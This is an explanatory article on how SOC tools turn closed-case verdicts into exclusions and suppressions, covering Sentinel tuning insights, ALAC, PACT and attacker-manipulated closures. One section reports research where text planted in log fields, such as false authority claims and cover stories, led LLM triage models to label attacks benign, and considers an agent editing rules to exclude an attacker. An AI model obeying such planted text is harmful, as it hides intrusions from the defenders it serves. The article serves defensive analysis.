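# Suppression and Tuning Rules Derived from Closed Security Cases

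## How a closed case becomes a rule that hides later alerts

Suppression and tuning rules stop a security tool from showing analysts kinds of alerts previously judged harmless. Organisations need them because analysts in security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks on an organisation's computers, receive far more alerts than they can investigate. People have traditionally written these rules by hand, but a growing number of products now derive them from the verdicts that analysts or AI agents recorded on past cases. This saves a lot of work when the verdicts are right. But if an attacker can cause a few wrong verdicts, the resulting rule can hide alerts about the attacker's later activity until someone removes the rule.

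### From event to closure

An event is one record in a log, such as a network connection, a login or the start of a program. A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects events from across an organisation and runs detection rules over them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) describes a detection rule as a standing query, a pattern that the system tests against every record in the stream. A match raises an alert. XDR (extended detection and response) products do similar work and connect detection and response across devices, identities, email and cloud services.

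An intruder inside a network often scans a machine's ports, the numbered channels on which it accepts connections, to learn which services it runs. *Potential Network Scan Detected*, a rule from the software company Elastic's library, counts how many different ports each internal address contacts on each target within one minute. It raises an alert at fifty ports, or at five from a list of thirteen sensitive ones, such as those for remote login. The security team's own vulnerability scanners, which probe machines for weaknesses, also trigger the rule, and port counts alone cannot distinguish them from intruders.

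Related alerts go into a case, which some products call an incident, and someone has to decide what it means. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes the first tier of this work as a choice between closing an alert and escalating it for deeper analysis, and notes that a closed alert may get no further review. Analysts are under heavy pressure to close alerts. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite a measurement at one centre where between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts arrived each day. True attacks made up 0.01% of them, or roughly two to thirteen a day, and another 49% were correct matches on activity that had a business reason.

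Closing a case leaves a short record: a verdict, a reason and perhaps some comments. The verdict, or disposition, usually takes one of these forms:

- True positive: the alert pointed to a real threat.
- False positive: the alert was a mistake, because of faulty rule logic or bad data.
- Benign positive: the activity really happened and the rule matched it correctly, but someone had authorised it.

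Microsoft makes the choice mandatory in Sentinel, its SIEM, and adds "undetermined" for cases that nobody could settle. An answer on Microsoft Q&A, the company's support forum, gives a penetration test (an attack an organisation orders on itself) as an example of a benign positive. The authorised scanner belongs in the same class.

The distinction between false positives and expected activity matters for tuning. In its instructions for Defender XDR, Microsoft tells analysts that they generally won't want to see false positives again, but that alerts on expected activity can still help catch real threats. Microsoft uses the term "false positive" more loosely in its Sentinel guide, which lists deliberate scanning from known addresses as a common cause. So an exclusion for a scanner often turns off, for that one source, a rule that was working properly.

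Closures already informed tuning before any AI agent read them. When Microsoft made the closing reason compulsory in Sentinel, it said one purpose was to tune out false positives. But a closure does not always record a person's considered judgement. Santana Mariano (2024), in *Incidents in Microsoft Sentinel Auto-Closing Without Automation Rules*, asked why incidents about unfamiliar sign-ins kept closing themselves as benign positives. The sign-in service had dismissed the risk after the user took some action, such as completing an extra authentication step, but the resulting closure looks much like an analyst's verdict in the case history.

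### Where a team can cut the noise

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran explain why the maintainer of a noisy rule has few good options. The team rarely has the authority to remove whatever causes the alerts. Rewriting the rule more precisely takes a lot of work, and is impossible if the log contains nothing that separates the harmless case from the harmful one. Lowering the severity doesn't reduce the number of alerts, and deleting the rule gives up its coverage. Adding an exception for the one known source takes little work and keeps the rule active for everything else.

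That exception can be applied at several points between the event and the analyst's screen. Elastic's *Reduce noise and false positives* lists the main ones in order, and Microsoft's products add automatic closing at the end. Where the exception is applied determines how much evidence remains if it turns out to be wrong.

| Place | Applied to the scanner | What a later reviewer can find |
| --- | --- | --- |
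| The rule's query or threshold | Raise the limit from fifty ports to several hundred | No alert for scans under the new limit; the source logs, if the organisation kept them; the change itself, if the team tracks versions |
| Exclusion, before the tool writes an alert | Ignore matches from the scanner's address | No alert; the source logs, if the organisation kept them; the text of the exclusion |
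| Grouping, after the first alert | One alert per source address per hour | One alert, with a count of the matches folded into it |
| Auto-close, after the alert exists | Close every port-scan case from that address | The whole case, with a closing reason and comments |

Sources use the word "suppression" differently. Elastic uses it only for grouping, while Dhananjeyan and Kumaran use it for edits to a rule's text. In the broad sense, it covers any automatic step that keeps a matching alert from reaching an analyst, including every entry in the table.

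Changing the threshold has the broadest effect of these options because it applies to every source. With a limit of several hundred ports, an intruder on any machine could try two hundred unnoticed, provided few of them were on the sensitive list. An exclusion is narrower, but it leaves a gap in the alert history exactly where a reviewer would look. In Sentinel, the exclusion can be written into the query or kept in a watchlist, a separate list of entities (users, hosts, addresses, files and similar objects named in alerts) that the query checks. Microsoft recommends watchlists where possible because analysts can add an entry without editing the rule, and several rules can use the same list. However, one wrong entry then causes all of those rules to miss activity they should detect.

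Grouping keeps more, though how much depends on the type of rule. Elastic's *Suppress detection alerts* explains that for simple query rules, an analyst can open every event included in the count. For other types, including the port-scan rule, the investigation view shows only the events tied to the alert that the tool created. If an intruder took over the scanner and scanned from it within the hour, the new scan would only raise the count on an existing alert. By default, the grouping window resets when an analyst closes the alert, so the next match creates a new alert, but an administrator can turn off this reset.

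Auto-closing an alert preserves the most information. Sentinel's automation rules close the matching incident, record why, and expire after 24 hours unless someone sets a later date. In Defender for Endpoint, alerts that a rule resolves stay visible in the resolved part of the queue, while alerts that a rule hides disappear from the entire system. Microsoft's *New Built-in Alert Tuning Rules optimize your incident and alert queues* (2026) announced twelve rules for informational and low-severity email alerts, active from 5 February 2026 unless a customer opted out. For some of these alert types, an automated investigation runs immediately and reopens the alert if it finds something that needs review. itelio's *New built in alert tuning rules for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* describes another set, which turns certain endpoint alerts into "behavior" records that create no incident but that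 analysts can still search.

### The loop

So far, a person has decided which exception to write. The systems discussed here automate some or all of that decision in four steps. Suppose the scanner sweeps the servers every night, and in one month analysts close thirty port-scan cases as benign positives.

1. The tool collects closures. For each case it reads the disposition, the detection rule that fired, the entities involved, and perhaps the analyst's comment ("authorised scanner").
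2. It looks for what the closures share. The thirty cases have different targets and times, but the same detection rule and the same source address.
3. It proposes or applies a derived rule: an exclusion, a suppression, a threshold or a written lesson for an AI agent. In this case the obvious candidate is to ignore port scans from that address, an example that Microsoft itself used when it announced such a feature for Sentinel. A person may have to approve the proposal, or the tool may act alone.
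4. The derived rule runs on future events. The nightly sweep no longer reaches an analyst.

Most of the risk enters at the second step, because thirty closures are consistent with more than one rule. They fit an exclusion for one address under one detection rule, for that address under every detection rule, or for the whole block of addresses around it. When an analyst builds an exception by hand in Sentinel, the tool suggests entities that may have caused the false positive, and the analyst can widen a single address to its subnet. To keep an exclusion narrow, Microsoft advises requiring two attributes together, such as an address and a user. An automated tool must also choose how wide to make the exclusion, and that choice determines the size of the standing blind spot, which is the future malicious events hidden from analysts until someone removes the rule. Even the narrowest exclusion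 for the scanner has a blind spot, since an intruder who takes over the scanner can map the network from it without raising this alert.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, built a small version of the loop into a simulated technology company of 200 people. During a twelve-hour warm-up, the system learned which detection rules fired on which entities during harmless activity, then suppressed those pairs. False positives fell from 4,310 a day to 62, and the share of attacks that the rules caught fell from 69% to 60%. The simulator knew which activity was harmless, so the nine-point drop is roughly how much detection is lost to tuning when the records are accurate. Most teams would accept that loss, since nobody can read 4,310 false alarms a day.

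The loop also does little to correct its own errors. Once an exclusion is in place, matching events produce no alerts, so no new closure can contradict the old ones. Auto-close keeps producing closures with the original verdict, and a tool that counts these as new evidence will assign that verdict more confidence even though no one has looked again. Rules are therefore removed only if someone goes back to check them, and exclusions tend to stay in place for years.

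### How a closure can be wrong on purpose

Honest mistakes already put false closures into the record. Tsegai and colleagues gave 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks, to AI agents built on large language models and organised in five common ways. Each of the five designs missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. When an agent's searches for surrounding activity found nothing, four of the designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, apparently treating the lack of results as evidence that the alert was harmless. Nearly all of these attack alerts came from scans of web servers, so the exact rates may not apply to other attacks. A redesigned agent, with one component to challenge each proposed verdict and another to judge the dispute, missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. However, it sent 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others.

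A manipulated closure is one in which an attacker has caused the verdict or reason to be wrong. An attacker could do this by staging activity that looks routine, so that an analyst investigating real alerts in good faith sees only evidence that supports a harmless explanation. This method is the hardest to detect afterwards, because a second analyst with the same evidence would probably agree with the first.

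Misleading text in the evidence can also get a malicious case closed as benign. Outsiders write many of the fields in a security log, such as the web address they request or the username they try. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, added text to such fields and asked gpt-4o-mini to classify the log entries. Blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions never worked. False claims of authority got 68% of malicious entries labelled benign under the plainest prompt, and between 15% and 33% under three sets of defences. gpt-4o-mini is old by now, but newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Canale let an automated attacker revise its text after seeing each verdict. Gemini 4 wrongly closed 4 of 28 attack cases without the attacker's text. On its first attempt, the attacker used plausible cover stories to get 17% of the remaining cases closed, and further attempts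 gained nothing more.

When Canale tested a complete pipeline, in which several alerts usually covered each attack, all seven attacks that the automated attacker targeted remained visible. This is reassuring about immediate detection but less reassuring about later detection, because the model still closed two of the targeted alerts, and a tool that derives rules from closures would have treated both as harmless.

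An attacker who has taken over an analyst's account can close cases directly, without persuading anyone, and Defender XDR lets an analyst classify a whole group of similar alerts at once. An insider can do the same from a legitimate account, with a comment in the team's usual style and no suspicious login to reveal it. Someone who controls a user's account and authentication device might be able to trigger closures that follow from that user's own action, like those in Santana Mariano's question.

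These routes all leave largely the same record for a tool to collect. Each closure has a disposition, a reason and possibly a comment, in the same format as thousands of legitimate closures. The name on the closure may help an investigator later, but only if someone already suspects that account.

### Retrained classifiers and hijacked agents

A similar problem, which calls for a different remedy, arises when past verdicts train a classifier. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system at the security company Sophos that learned from analysts' past decisions to predict whether a new alert deserved investigation. Over six months, it cut the alerts shown to analysts by 61%, with a false negative rate of 1.36%. False closures could mislead this system too. Its inputs are fairly transparent, since they are largely figures on how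 analysts recently treated similar alerts, and an analyst can see how those figures affect a score. But the system combines them using fitted weights, and a reviewer can't read through the weights and remove the one that hides an attack, the way they could question, date and delete a written exclusion for a scanner's address.

The other problem is the hijacked agent. Pandey and Bhujang assumed a model that could not call tools or change the SIEM, so planted text could at worst corrupt a verdict or a piece of advice. If the same model could edit detection rules, planted text might instruct it to exclude the attacker's address. An agent that complied would be following instructions from someone with no right to give them, and the usual remedy is to restrict what the agent may do after reading untrusted text. That remedy does much less against manipulated closures, which don't need to contain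 any instructions. The tool is doing its intended job when it reads thirty cases marked harmless, finds the address they share and writes an exclusion.

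## ALAC and later research: discard rules and thresholds learned from analysts' labels

Researchers were turning analysts' verdicts into rules before current products did. Pietraszek (2006), in *Alert Classification to Reduce False Positives in Intrusion Detection*, a doctoral thesis from IBM's laboratory in Zurich, described the Adaptive Learner for Alert Classification (ALAC), a 2004 prototype. ALAC classified alerts from an intrusion detection system, a sensor that checks network traffic for signs of attack. It is a borderline case of a derived rule because, like the Sophos system, it retrained a classifier on past verdicts, but that classifier was a list of if-then rules. Pietraszek rejected neural networks and other opaque methods because analysts needed to be able to check what the system had learned.

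### How ALAC wrote its rules

The analyst marked each alert true or false, and ALAC used the labelled alerts as training examples. For each alert, it recorded the source and destination, the signature (the attack pattern that the traffic had matched), the part of the network and the operating systems involved. It added counts of similar alerts over the last one, five and thirty minutes, and of recent alerts that it had itself classed as intrusions.

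A rule-learning algorithm called RIPPER then looked for conditions that separated the false alerts from the true ones:

1. It split the labelled alerts into a growing set and a pruning set.
2. It started with an empty rule, which matches everything, and added one condition at a time, such as "the source is an internal machine". Each time it chose the condition that best separated the two classes, and it stopped when the rule matched no true alerts in the growing set.
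3. It removed conditions if this improved the rule's score on the pruning set. The score was (p − n)/(p + n), where p is the number of false alerts the rule matched and n the number of true ones. This strips out conditions that only fit accidents of the growing set.
4. It kept the rule if it was wrong less than half the time and didn't make the list too complicated. Then it set aside the alerts that the rule covered and grew another rule for the rest.
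5. At the end it went back over the list, grew two alternatives to each rule, and kept whichever version gave the most compact description of the data.

RIPPER writes rules only for the rarer class and gives every unmatched alert the other label. Pietraszek considered a missed attack far worse than a false alarm, so ALAC counted every true alert fifty times. In one of the two test datasets, 11,709 true alerts therefore counted as about 585,000, against 48,103 false ones. This made false alerts the rarer class, so the rules described false alerts and ALAC classed any alert that matched no rule as true. This default is safer because an alert unlike any in the record goes to the analyst.

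ALAC rebuilt the whole list only when its weighted accuracy fell below a set level, not after every label. Each rebuild used all the labels collected so far. Pietraszek noted that a real deployment would have to limit the training data to a recent window, because otherwise the data would keep growing.

### Recommending and discarding

In recommender mode, the analyst saw every alert with a proposed label and corrected the label if it was wrong. In agent mode, ALAC discarded an alert if a rule classified it as false with at least 90% confidence. ALAC estimated that confidence from the rule's record on the training data. It forwarded all other alerts, plus a random sample of those it would otherwise have discarded. Pietraszek added the sample so that analysts would still label some of these alerts and their labels could be used to correct the rules.

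Pietraszek tested both modes on two datasets. DARPA 1999 is simulated traffic from a fictitious military base, with a published list of the attacks and some well-known artefacts. The other dataset covers one month on a real corporate network, and Pietraszek, working alone, labelled its 47,099 alerts. With a sampling rate of 0.25, agent mode discarded about 60% of the false alerts in the DARPA data and misclassified 2.6% of the true ones. On the corporate data, it discarded 38% and misclassified 0.65%.

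About half of these misclassified true alerts still reached the analyst, so roughly 1.3% and 0.3% of true alerts were discarded unseen. Pietraszek pointed out that this was fewer than the errors in recommender mode, but the comparison makes the agent look better than it was, because in recommender mode the analyst saw every error and could fix it. The percentages also count alerts rather than attacks, and a single wide scan in the DARPA data could produce thousands of alerts. The agent could discard every alert from an intrusion that raised only three without changing the rate much.

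At lower sampling rates, ALAC's recorded error rate fell even though it discarded more attacks. The system could count an error only if the analyst saw the alert and corrected its label, and a smaller sample showed the analyst fewer errors. In a later test in the thesis, with a sampling rate of 0.3 and fewer inputs, recommender mode mislabelled 326 true alerts on the DARPA data. Agent mode recorded 188 such errors but actually made 395. A cruder agent that ignored confidence recorded 198 and made 573. A team can still estimate the hidden errors from the sample, provided that the analyst labels the sampled alerts correctly.

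Pietraszek also tried ALAC+, which combined two classifiers trained with different weights and passed an alert to the analyst unlabelled when their labels differed. In agent mode, this cut the actual number of misclassified true alerts on the corporate data from about 18 to 7, with 12.6% of alerts left unlabelled. It made no meaningful difference on the DARPA data.

Discarding alerts without review is still risky with current models. In one experiment, Canale gave every alert to a language model that had not learned from anyone's labels. The model closed about 90% of the false alerts, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included an attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks had no alert left in the analysts' queue. These miss rates are much higher than ALAC's, although ALAC had an easier task because it could learn from many near-identical alerts.

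### A rule that covered too much

ALAC's rules rarely specified a source address. They usually referred to classes of machines and recent counts, so a typical rule was broader than the exclusion for one scanner that an analyst might write by hand. Pietraszek's example of an overly general rule classes an alert as false if the source is an internal machine and its operating system falls in the category "other", regardless of the signature, target or time. An intruder on any such machine could scan, guess passwords or attack a server, and the rule would class every resulting alert as false.

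Rules like this came from the settings meant to prevent missed attacks. When Pietraszek compared the two ways of running RIPPER, rules describing false alerts did better than rules describing true ones if missed attacks were penalized heavily, but they tended to be too general and hard to interpret. Pietraszek suggested listing with each rule the addresses and signatures of the alerts it was learned from, or steering the search towards those attributes. Either change would help a reviewer see that a rule about "other" machines was based on, say, two printers and one signature.

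This rule can be dangerous even if analysts label every alert honestly, because the algorithm can still learn it when no machine in the class has ever been attacked. False labels could keep the rule in use after an attack has begun. Pietraszek did not test this effect, but it can be inferred from how the algorithm works.

Suppose machines in the class have produced 1,000 false alerts, and an intruder on one of them then sets off 20 true alerts. If those 20 are labeled correctly, they are weighted to count as 1,000. If some attribute separates them from the routine alerts, such as a new signature, RIPPER is likely to add a condition that excludes them. If nothing separates them, the two-condition rule is now right for only half of the weighted alerts. This puts its confidence far below 90%, so the analyst sees the alerts.

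If the intruder gets all 20 labelled false, the rule matches 1,020 false alerts and no true ones. RIPPER then has no true alerts to exclude by adding another condition, and the agent goes on discarding alerts from every machine in the class, including machines the intruder hasn't touched yet. If nothing separates the true alerts from the false ones, the attack would still work with two correct labels. Those two would count as 100 true alerts against 1,018 false ones, which leaves the confidence at about 91% if ALAC calculates it on the weighted examples. A third would bring it down to 87%. The weighting helps a lot here, because without it the rule would stay at 98% confidence even if all 20 labels were correct.

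A few correct labels on randomly sampled alerts could remove a discard rule learned from false labels, but only once ALAC relearned its rules, which it did when accuracy over all alerts dropped far enough. A handful of errors about one class of machine might not lower accuracy that much. In recommender mode on the corporate data, ALAC did all its relearning in roughly the first 30% of the alerts, and the rules stayed the same after that. When it did relearn, it used the old false labels as well as the new labels.

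Other ALAC rules used earlier classifications as inputs, so an error could spread within minutes, before any retraining. One such rule classed an alert as false if similar alerts had appeared recently and ALAC had classed no alert in the last minute as an intrusion. Pietraszek warned that one misclassified alert at the start of an attack can cause the system to miss the linked alerts that follow. ALAC+ dropped these inputs, partly because analysts often label alerts in groups, out of order.

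Pietraszek acknowledged that an attacker might trick the system into labelling real attacks as false, and recommended using only recommender mode to limit this risk. That only works if analysts keep checking the proposed labels, and Pietraszek also warned that they may stop reading alerts marked false if the system is usually right. RIPPER tolerates some noise, but Pietraszek did not know how much mislabelling ALAC could tolerate and proposed adding artificial errors to find out. Random errors would be a fairly easy test because they would be spread across the dataset, while an attacker would concentrate them on one kind of alert.

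### Clusters that became filters

The thesis's second system is closer to an automatic exclusion. It uses CLARAty, an algorithm by Klaus Julisch that groups alerts by making their descriptions less specific in steps. A single address becomes a block of addresses, and a port number becomes "web ports" and then "any port". When enough alerts share the same general description, CLARAty outputs that description as a cluster and starts again on the rest. Julisch had analysts review the clusters before using them as filters. Pietraszek automated this step. If a week's cluster contained only false alerts, its description became a filter that discarded matching alerts the following week.

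Pietraszek ran the system retrospectively on six months of alerts from 20 customers of IBM's managed security service, about 13.8 million alerts. The filters removed 63% of alerts on average. On the DARPA data they removed more than half of all alerts and about 1% of the true ones, and on the corporate network they removed no true alerts. But results varied widely among the 20 customers. For one of them, the filters would have discarded 105 of 107 true alerts, and four clusters accounted for all of that loss. Five other customers would have lost significantly more than 1% of their true alerts. Pietraszek called the system "safe and robust" overall, which is hard to reconcile with the results for these six customers.

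For these customers, analysts attached alerts to security incidents, and Pietraszek counted every unattached alert as false. The analysts were trying to find incidents and had little reason to attach every related alert, so identical alerts sometimes ended up with opposite labels. With this kind of labeling, an alert from a real attack can be counted as false because nobody linked it to an incident, even if no analyst recorded it as a false positive.

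A cluster with even one true label could not become a filter, which is a much stricter test than ALAC's 90% confidence. The filters also expired after a week, when the system recalculated them. In live use, though, this expiry might achieve little. Nobody could attach a discarded alert to an incident, so if the log kept those alerts, the next week's clustering would count them as false and produce the same filter again. Pietraszek's test could not reveal this loop, because analysts could review the whole stream before the filters ran. Having someone approve every filter would make the loop less likely, but Pietraszek wanted to avoid bringing back the manual work.

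### Feedback that changes scores

Most later research gave up readable rules. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes classifiers trained on analysts' triage decisions as a common way to filter alerts before they reach the queue. It defines the goal as suppressing at least a target share of alerts while suppressing as few malicious ones as possible. If the evaluation labels come from the same analysts, suppressing an attack they mistook for harmless activity counts as correct.

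Disagreement between analysts might expose some false labels, but it can also be legitimate. *REFINE* (2026) adapts an AI triage agent to analysts' past decisions to escalate or dismiss one type of alert. It treats conflicting labels as differences in judgement, since two analysts may reasonably apply different standards or know different things about a case. This is sensible for ordinary security work, but it means that a conflict between a manipulated closure and an honest one isn't by itself a sign that anything is wrong.

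Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, tested a system that requests only a small number of labels from analysts. A classifier made of many small decision trees first gives each alert a score between 0 and 1, and the analyst sees the alert if its score reaches a threshold. The classifier uses only five inputs: the alert's category, its severity, the source and destination ports, and the time since the previous alert.

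A monitor tracks the scores and requests feedback when their recent average moves away from the earlier one. The system then selects a batch from the last 5,000 events, half of it the alerts closest to the threshold and half those with the highest scores. Once it has at least 32 labels, the system adds ten rounds of new trees fitted to them, then waits for 2,000 events before it can update again.

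Feedback therefore changes the scores but not the threshold. Ndichu and colleagues set the threshold once, on the last fifth of the training data, and did not recalibrate it after updates in the main runs. Lowering an alert's score can hide it just as raising the threshold can. But new trees can lower the scores of one kind of alert and leave others almost unchanged, which a higher threshold cannot do.

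The tests used two public datasets. AIT-ADS has 587,943 alerts, about 1% of them malicious, with attacks spread over 23 days. BOTSv1 has about 5.1 million security events, and its malicious events fall in a 47-minute burst after 28 quiet days. The table compares the original classifier, one with a much higher threshold, and two forms of feedback.

| Dataset | Version | False alerts per million harmless events | Malicious events missed | Labels requested |
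| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIT-ADS | Original classifier | 9,532 | 41 | 0 |
| AIT-ADS | Higher threshold | 536 | 319 | 0 |
| AIT-ADS | Feedback on randomly chosen alerts | 16,590 | 37 | 682 |
| AIT-ADS | PACT | 5,467 | 45 | 532 |
| BOTSv1 | Original classifier | 27,023 | 3,280 | 0 |
| BOTSv1 | Higher threshold | 28 | 22,273 | 0 |
| BOTSv1 | Feedback on randomly chosen alerts | 999,455 | 0 | 782 |
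| BOTSv1 | PACT | 21,271 | 3,280 | 382 |

PACT reduced false alerts by 43% on AIT-ADS and 21% on BOTSv1. The total number of missed events barely changed, but detection became less even on AIT-ADS. The share of malicious events detected there, averaged over the stretches of the stream that contained an attack, fell from 82% to 72%. The tests used only two datasets and three random seeds, so they are modest evidence that the method would work elsewhere.

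The higher threshold shows the risk of tuning only for fewer false alerts. On BOTSv1, it almost eliminated them but hid about 19,000 more malicious events, over half of the attack. Ndichu and colleagues chose this threshold because it was the highest value that still caught at least 95% of attacks in the held-out training data, but the later attack scored lower than the earlier examples. A tool that raised its threshold each time analysts dismissed enough alerts could likewise hide much of an attack, even if every dismissal was correct.

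Ndichu and colleagues' simulated analyst always answered with the dataset's own label, so they did not test false feedback. Still, their results on BOTSv1 show how much influence a few labels can have. After 782 correct labels on randomly chosen alerts, in a stream of 3.4 million events, the classifier flagged almost every harmless event. A team would notice that failure immediately because of the flood of false alerts. Wrong labels that lowered the scores of one kind of attack would be harder to notice, because they would reduce the number of alerts, as the team wanted the system to do.

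An attacker would have less freedom to influence PACT through labels than ALAC, which learned from every alert the analyst reviewed. PACT selects the alerts it learns from, so closing hundreds of other cases as harmless would have no effect on it. But half of each batch consists of the highest-scoring alerts, where a detected attack is most likely to appear. On BOTSv1, the system made eight updates from 382 labels, about 48 per update. Someone who controlled the labels for one batch, perhaps through a stolen analyst account, would control all the new evidence behind that update.

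## Microsoft Sentinel: excluding entities found in false positives

Microsoft Sentinel has a feature called tuning insights in the editor where a team writes and changes its detection rules. It looks for entities that cases closed as false positives have in common and recommends excluding them. Each exclusion is one line in a rule that makes the rule ignore one entity, which is much easier to inspect than a classifier's weights. A person decides whether to accept each recommendation.

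A Microsoft employee posting as romarsia (2021) announced the feature in *Detection tuning* and called it a first step towards automated tuning. By romarsia's estimate, balancing missed attacks against false alarms can take up to 60% of the time needed to create a detection. The work gets much harder when an engineer must compare several entities across many incidents.

Five years later, in April 2026, Microsoft still labelled the feature a preview, not yet in general release, and does not seem to have completed or withdrawn it since. Microsoft now recommends a different type, custom detections, for new rules. But existing rules keep running, and *Detection and automation, reimagined* (Kumar, Pena and colleagues, 2026) still recommends the older type for firewall logs, the kind of data in the 2021 example. After 31 March 2027, Microsoft will offer Sentinel only through its Defender portal.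 Microsoft says the rule editor keeps its functions there, so tuning insights will probably survive the move.

### What the editor shows

A light bulb beside a rule means Sentinel has a recommendation for it. The insights in the editor cover the last 14 days. One pane shows the average number of alerts per incident, how many incidents are still open, and how many have been closed as true or false positives. Another lists the entities Sentinel recommends excluding. Clicking the plus sign next to an entity adds the exclusion to the rule's query.

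Microsoft says that machine learning models select the recommended entities, which it describes as "highly correlated" with incidents closed as false positives. It does not publish the measure of correlation, the smallest number of incidents that can produce a recommendation, or how much a true positive counts against an entity. An engineer can open the query behind the average in the workload pane, but Microsoft describes no such link for the recommended exclusions, so they are harder to check.

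Another pane shows the four entities that appear most often in the rule's alerts, regardless of verdict. In romarsia's example, a user called John.Snow appears in half of the alerts. Microsoft suggests moving such an entity into a separate rule or excluding it as noise. A separate rule is safer, because frequency alone doesn't indicate whether the activity is harmless. An intruder who used one stolen account for everything could easily put it at the top of the list.

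The recommendations depend on which verdict analysts choose. An authorised port scan is strictly a benign positive, but in the announcement's example an analyst closed an authorised scanner's incidents as false positives, and the documentation mentions only false positives as a source of exclusions. A team that labelled its scanner correctly might therefore never get the recommendation. The same limit probably also stops some unreliable closures from producing recommendations, such as the unfamiliar sign-ins in Santana Mariano's question, which were closed automatically as benign positives.

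### Two false positives out of seven

The 2021 example uses a ready-made, low-severity rule for Palo Alto firewall logs. According to its catalogue entry, *Palo Alto - possible internal to external port scanning*, the rule looks for internal machines whose connections to outside servers have ended in ten or more abrupt resets. Servers often send a reset when a machine tries a closed port, so many resets may mean that the machine is scanning. The rule ignores connections that the firewall refused and several common ports, including those for web traffic.

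Over 14 days the rule produced seven incidents. Analysts labelled five as true positives and two as false positives, and Sentinel recommended excluding the address 122.168.0.1. The organisation used that address for port scanning, so romarsia accepted the recommendation. The example is probably a staged demonstration, since the address falls outside the 10.x.x.x range that the catalogue entry gives for internal machines. It still shows that Sentinel can recommend an exclusion when only two of seven incidents are false positives.

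It is also an odd rule to tune, because five of its seven incidents were real and the exclusion would save analysts only about one closure a week.

romarsia does not say whether the address also appeared in any of the five true positives. If it did, the exclusion would have hidden at least one incident that an analyst had judged to be a real threat. An engineer could settle this by opening the five incidents, but nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone did.

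If one particular address appeared only in the two false positives, coincidence is fairly unlikely. Seven incidents contain 21 possible pairs, so an address that appeared in two of them at random would have a 1 in 21 chance of appearing in exactly those two. Coincidence is more likely when a tool searches every entity in the incidents, because each entity gives it another chance to find a match. The calculation also doesn't account for manipulated closures, where an attacker deliberately creates a perfect correlation by getting both incidents from one machine closed as false positives.

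The exclusion was justified because the organisation itself knew that the address belonged to a scanner. romarsia calls the decision straightforward for that reason and advises engineers to test and examine recommendations in general.

### If the two labels are wrong

Accepting the recommendation adds one line to the query. In its guide to false positives, Microsoft puts such lines near the beginning, before the query does any counting. For the port-scan rule, a line of that form would be:

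`| where SourceIP !in ('122.168.0.1')`

The operator `!in` means "is not in this list". The query drops every firewall record whose source is that address and passes the rest to the next step. The rule's count for that machine therefore stays at zero, however many resets it collects. The exclusion applies to every destination, port and time of day, so it covers far more than the activity in the two closed incidents.

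Suppose an intruder controls an office computer, and probes from it raise alerts on day 1 and day 3. An analyst blames a faulty update program and closes both incidents as false positives. Sentinel generates recommendations hourly, so the suggestion to exclude the computer's address could appear the same day. An engineer accepts it on day 8. By day 18 both incidents have dropped out of the 14-day window that the editor uses for its figures.

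The exclusion has no expiry date. If the intruder comes back six months later, this rule will still ignore the computer. It will also keep ignoring the address even if the network has since assigned it to another machine. There will be no new incidents to prompt anyone to correct the mistake, and Microsoft describes recommendations to add exclusions but none to remove them.

The damage is limited in other ways. The intruder's connections remain in the firewall logs for as long as the organisation keeps those logs. The exclusion changes only this rule, so a rule that watches for large uploads, or for contact with known malicious servers, would still work. Scanning outside servers is a fairly minor part of most intrusions. The same two labels could do more harm in a rule about suspicious sign-ins, where the excluded entity might be an administrator's account.

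### Scanners and shared entities

A dedicated scanner is close to the best case for excluding an entity. It is a single machine with one job, few people can log in to it, and nearly everything the rule would report about it is a scan someone ordered. An attacker has to take over the machine or its address to benefit from the exclusion. The security team can also check the scanner against its list of approved scanners before accepting the exclusion.

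When 300 employees use a remote desktop server at once, all their connections come from the server's address. If one employee's misconfigured program causes two false positives, the server is an obvious common factor, but excluding it stops the rule from reporting scans by any of the 300. An attacker with any stolen account that can log in to the server can then scan from it without being reported by the rule, even if they had no influence on the closures.

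Shared addresses are more likely than most to appear in two false positives because they appear in so much traffic. They should also appear in true positives, which should count against excluding them if Sentinel's models use true positives. But many rules go 14 days without a true positive, which leaves no such evidence against excluding the address.

Accounts can have the same problem. *Handling false positives in Azure Sentinel* (Shezaf, 2021) lists service principals, the accounts that software uses to sign in, as a common source of false positives. Several programs may share one such account, and its credentials may be stored in more than one place. If a team excludes the account from a sign-in rule, anyone who finds the credentials can use them from anywhere without triggering the rule.

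A narrower exclusion would require two things to match, such as the service account and the address it normally signs in from. Microsoft recommends this, but its sample code doesn't do it:

`| where IPAddress != '10.0.0.8' and UserPrincipalName != 'user@microsoft.com'`

This exception drops any record that matches either the address or the user, although Microsoft says it applies only if both values appear in the same alert. The line keeps a record only if its address and user both differ from the ones named, so all sign-ins from that address disappear, whoever made them, and so do all of that user's sign-ins from anywhere else. Replacing `and` with `or` would fix it. Shezaf published the same line in 2021. An engineer who copied it to make an exclusion safer would exclude too much, and would have little reason to notice, because the false positives would stop either way.

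Each of Sentinel's recommendations covers only a single entity. Practical 365's *Managing Exclusions for Microsoft Security Solutions* describes a more precise exclusion for a customer's server that triggered an incident every night during a scheduled backup. The consultant recommended matching the backup command and the software's name as well as the server. They left out the software's version so that the next update wouldn't break the exclusion. The rule would still apply to anything else an intruder did on that server. An engineer can start from Sentinel's recommendation but has to write extra conditions like these.

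### What the person accepting can check

Sentinel's design is more cautious than ALAC's agent mode, which discarded alerts on its own. Even a wrong recommendation changes nothing unless a person accepts it by clicking the plus sign. Each exclusion affects one rule, and anyone who can read the query can see which entity it ignores and delete the line.

Microsoft's audit log for detection rules can also record the change. It stores the settings before and after each edit, along with who made the edit, when, and from which address. If investigators later discover that an analyst's account was stolen, they can look for rules edited soon after that account closed cases. The log doesn't record which closures led to an exclusion, so they would have to work that out from the dates and entities.

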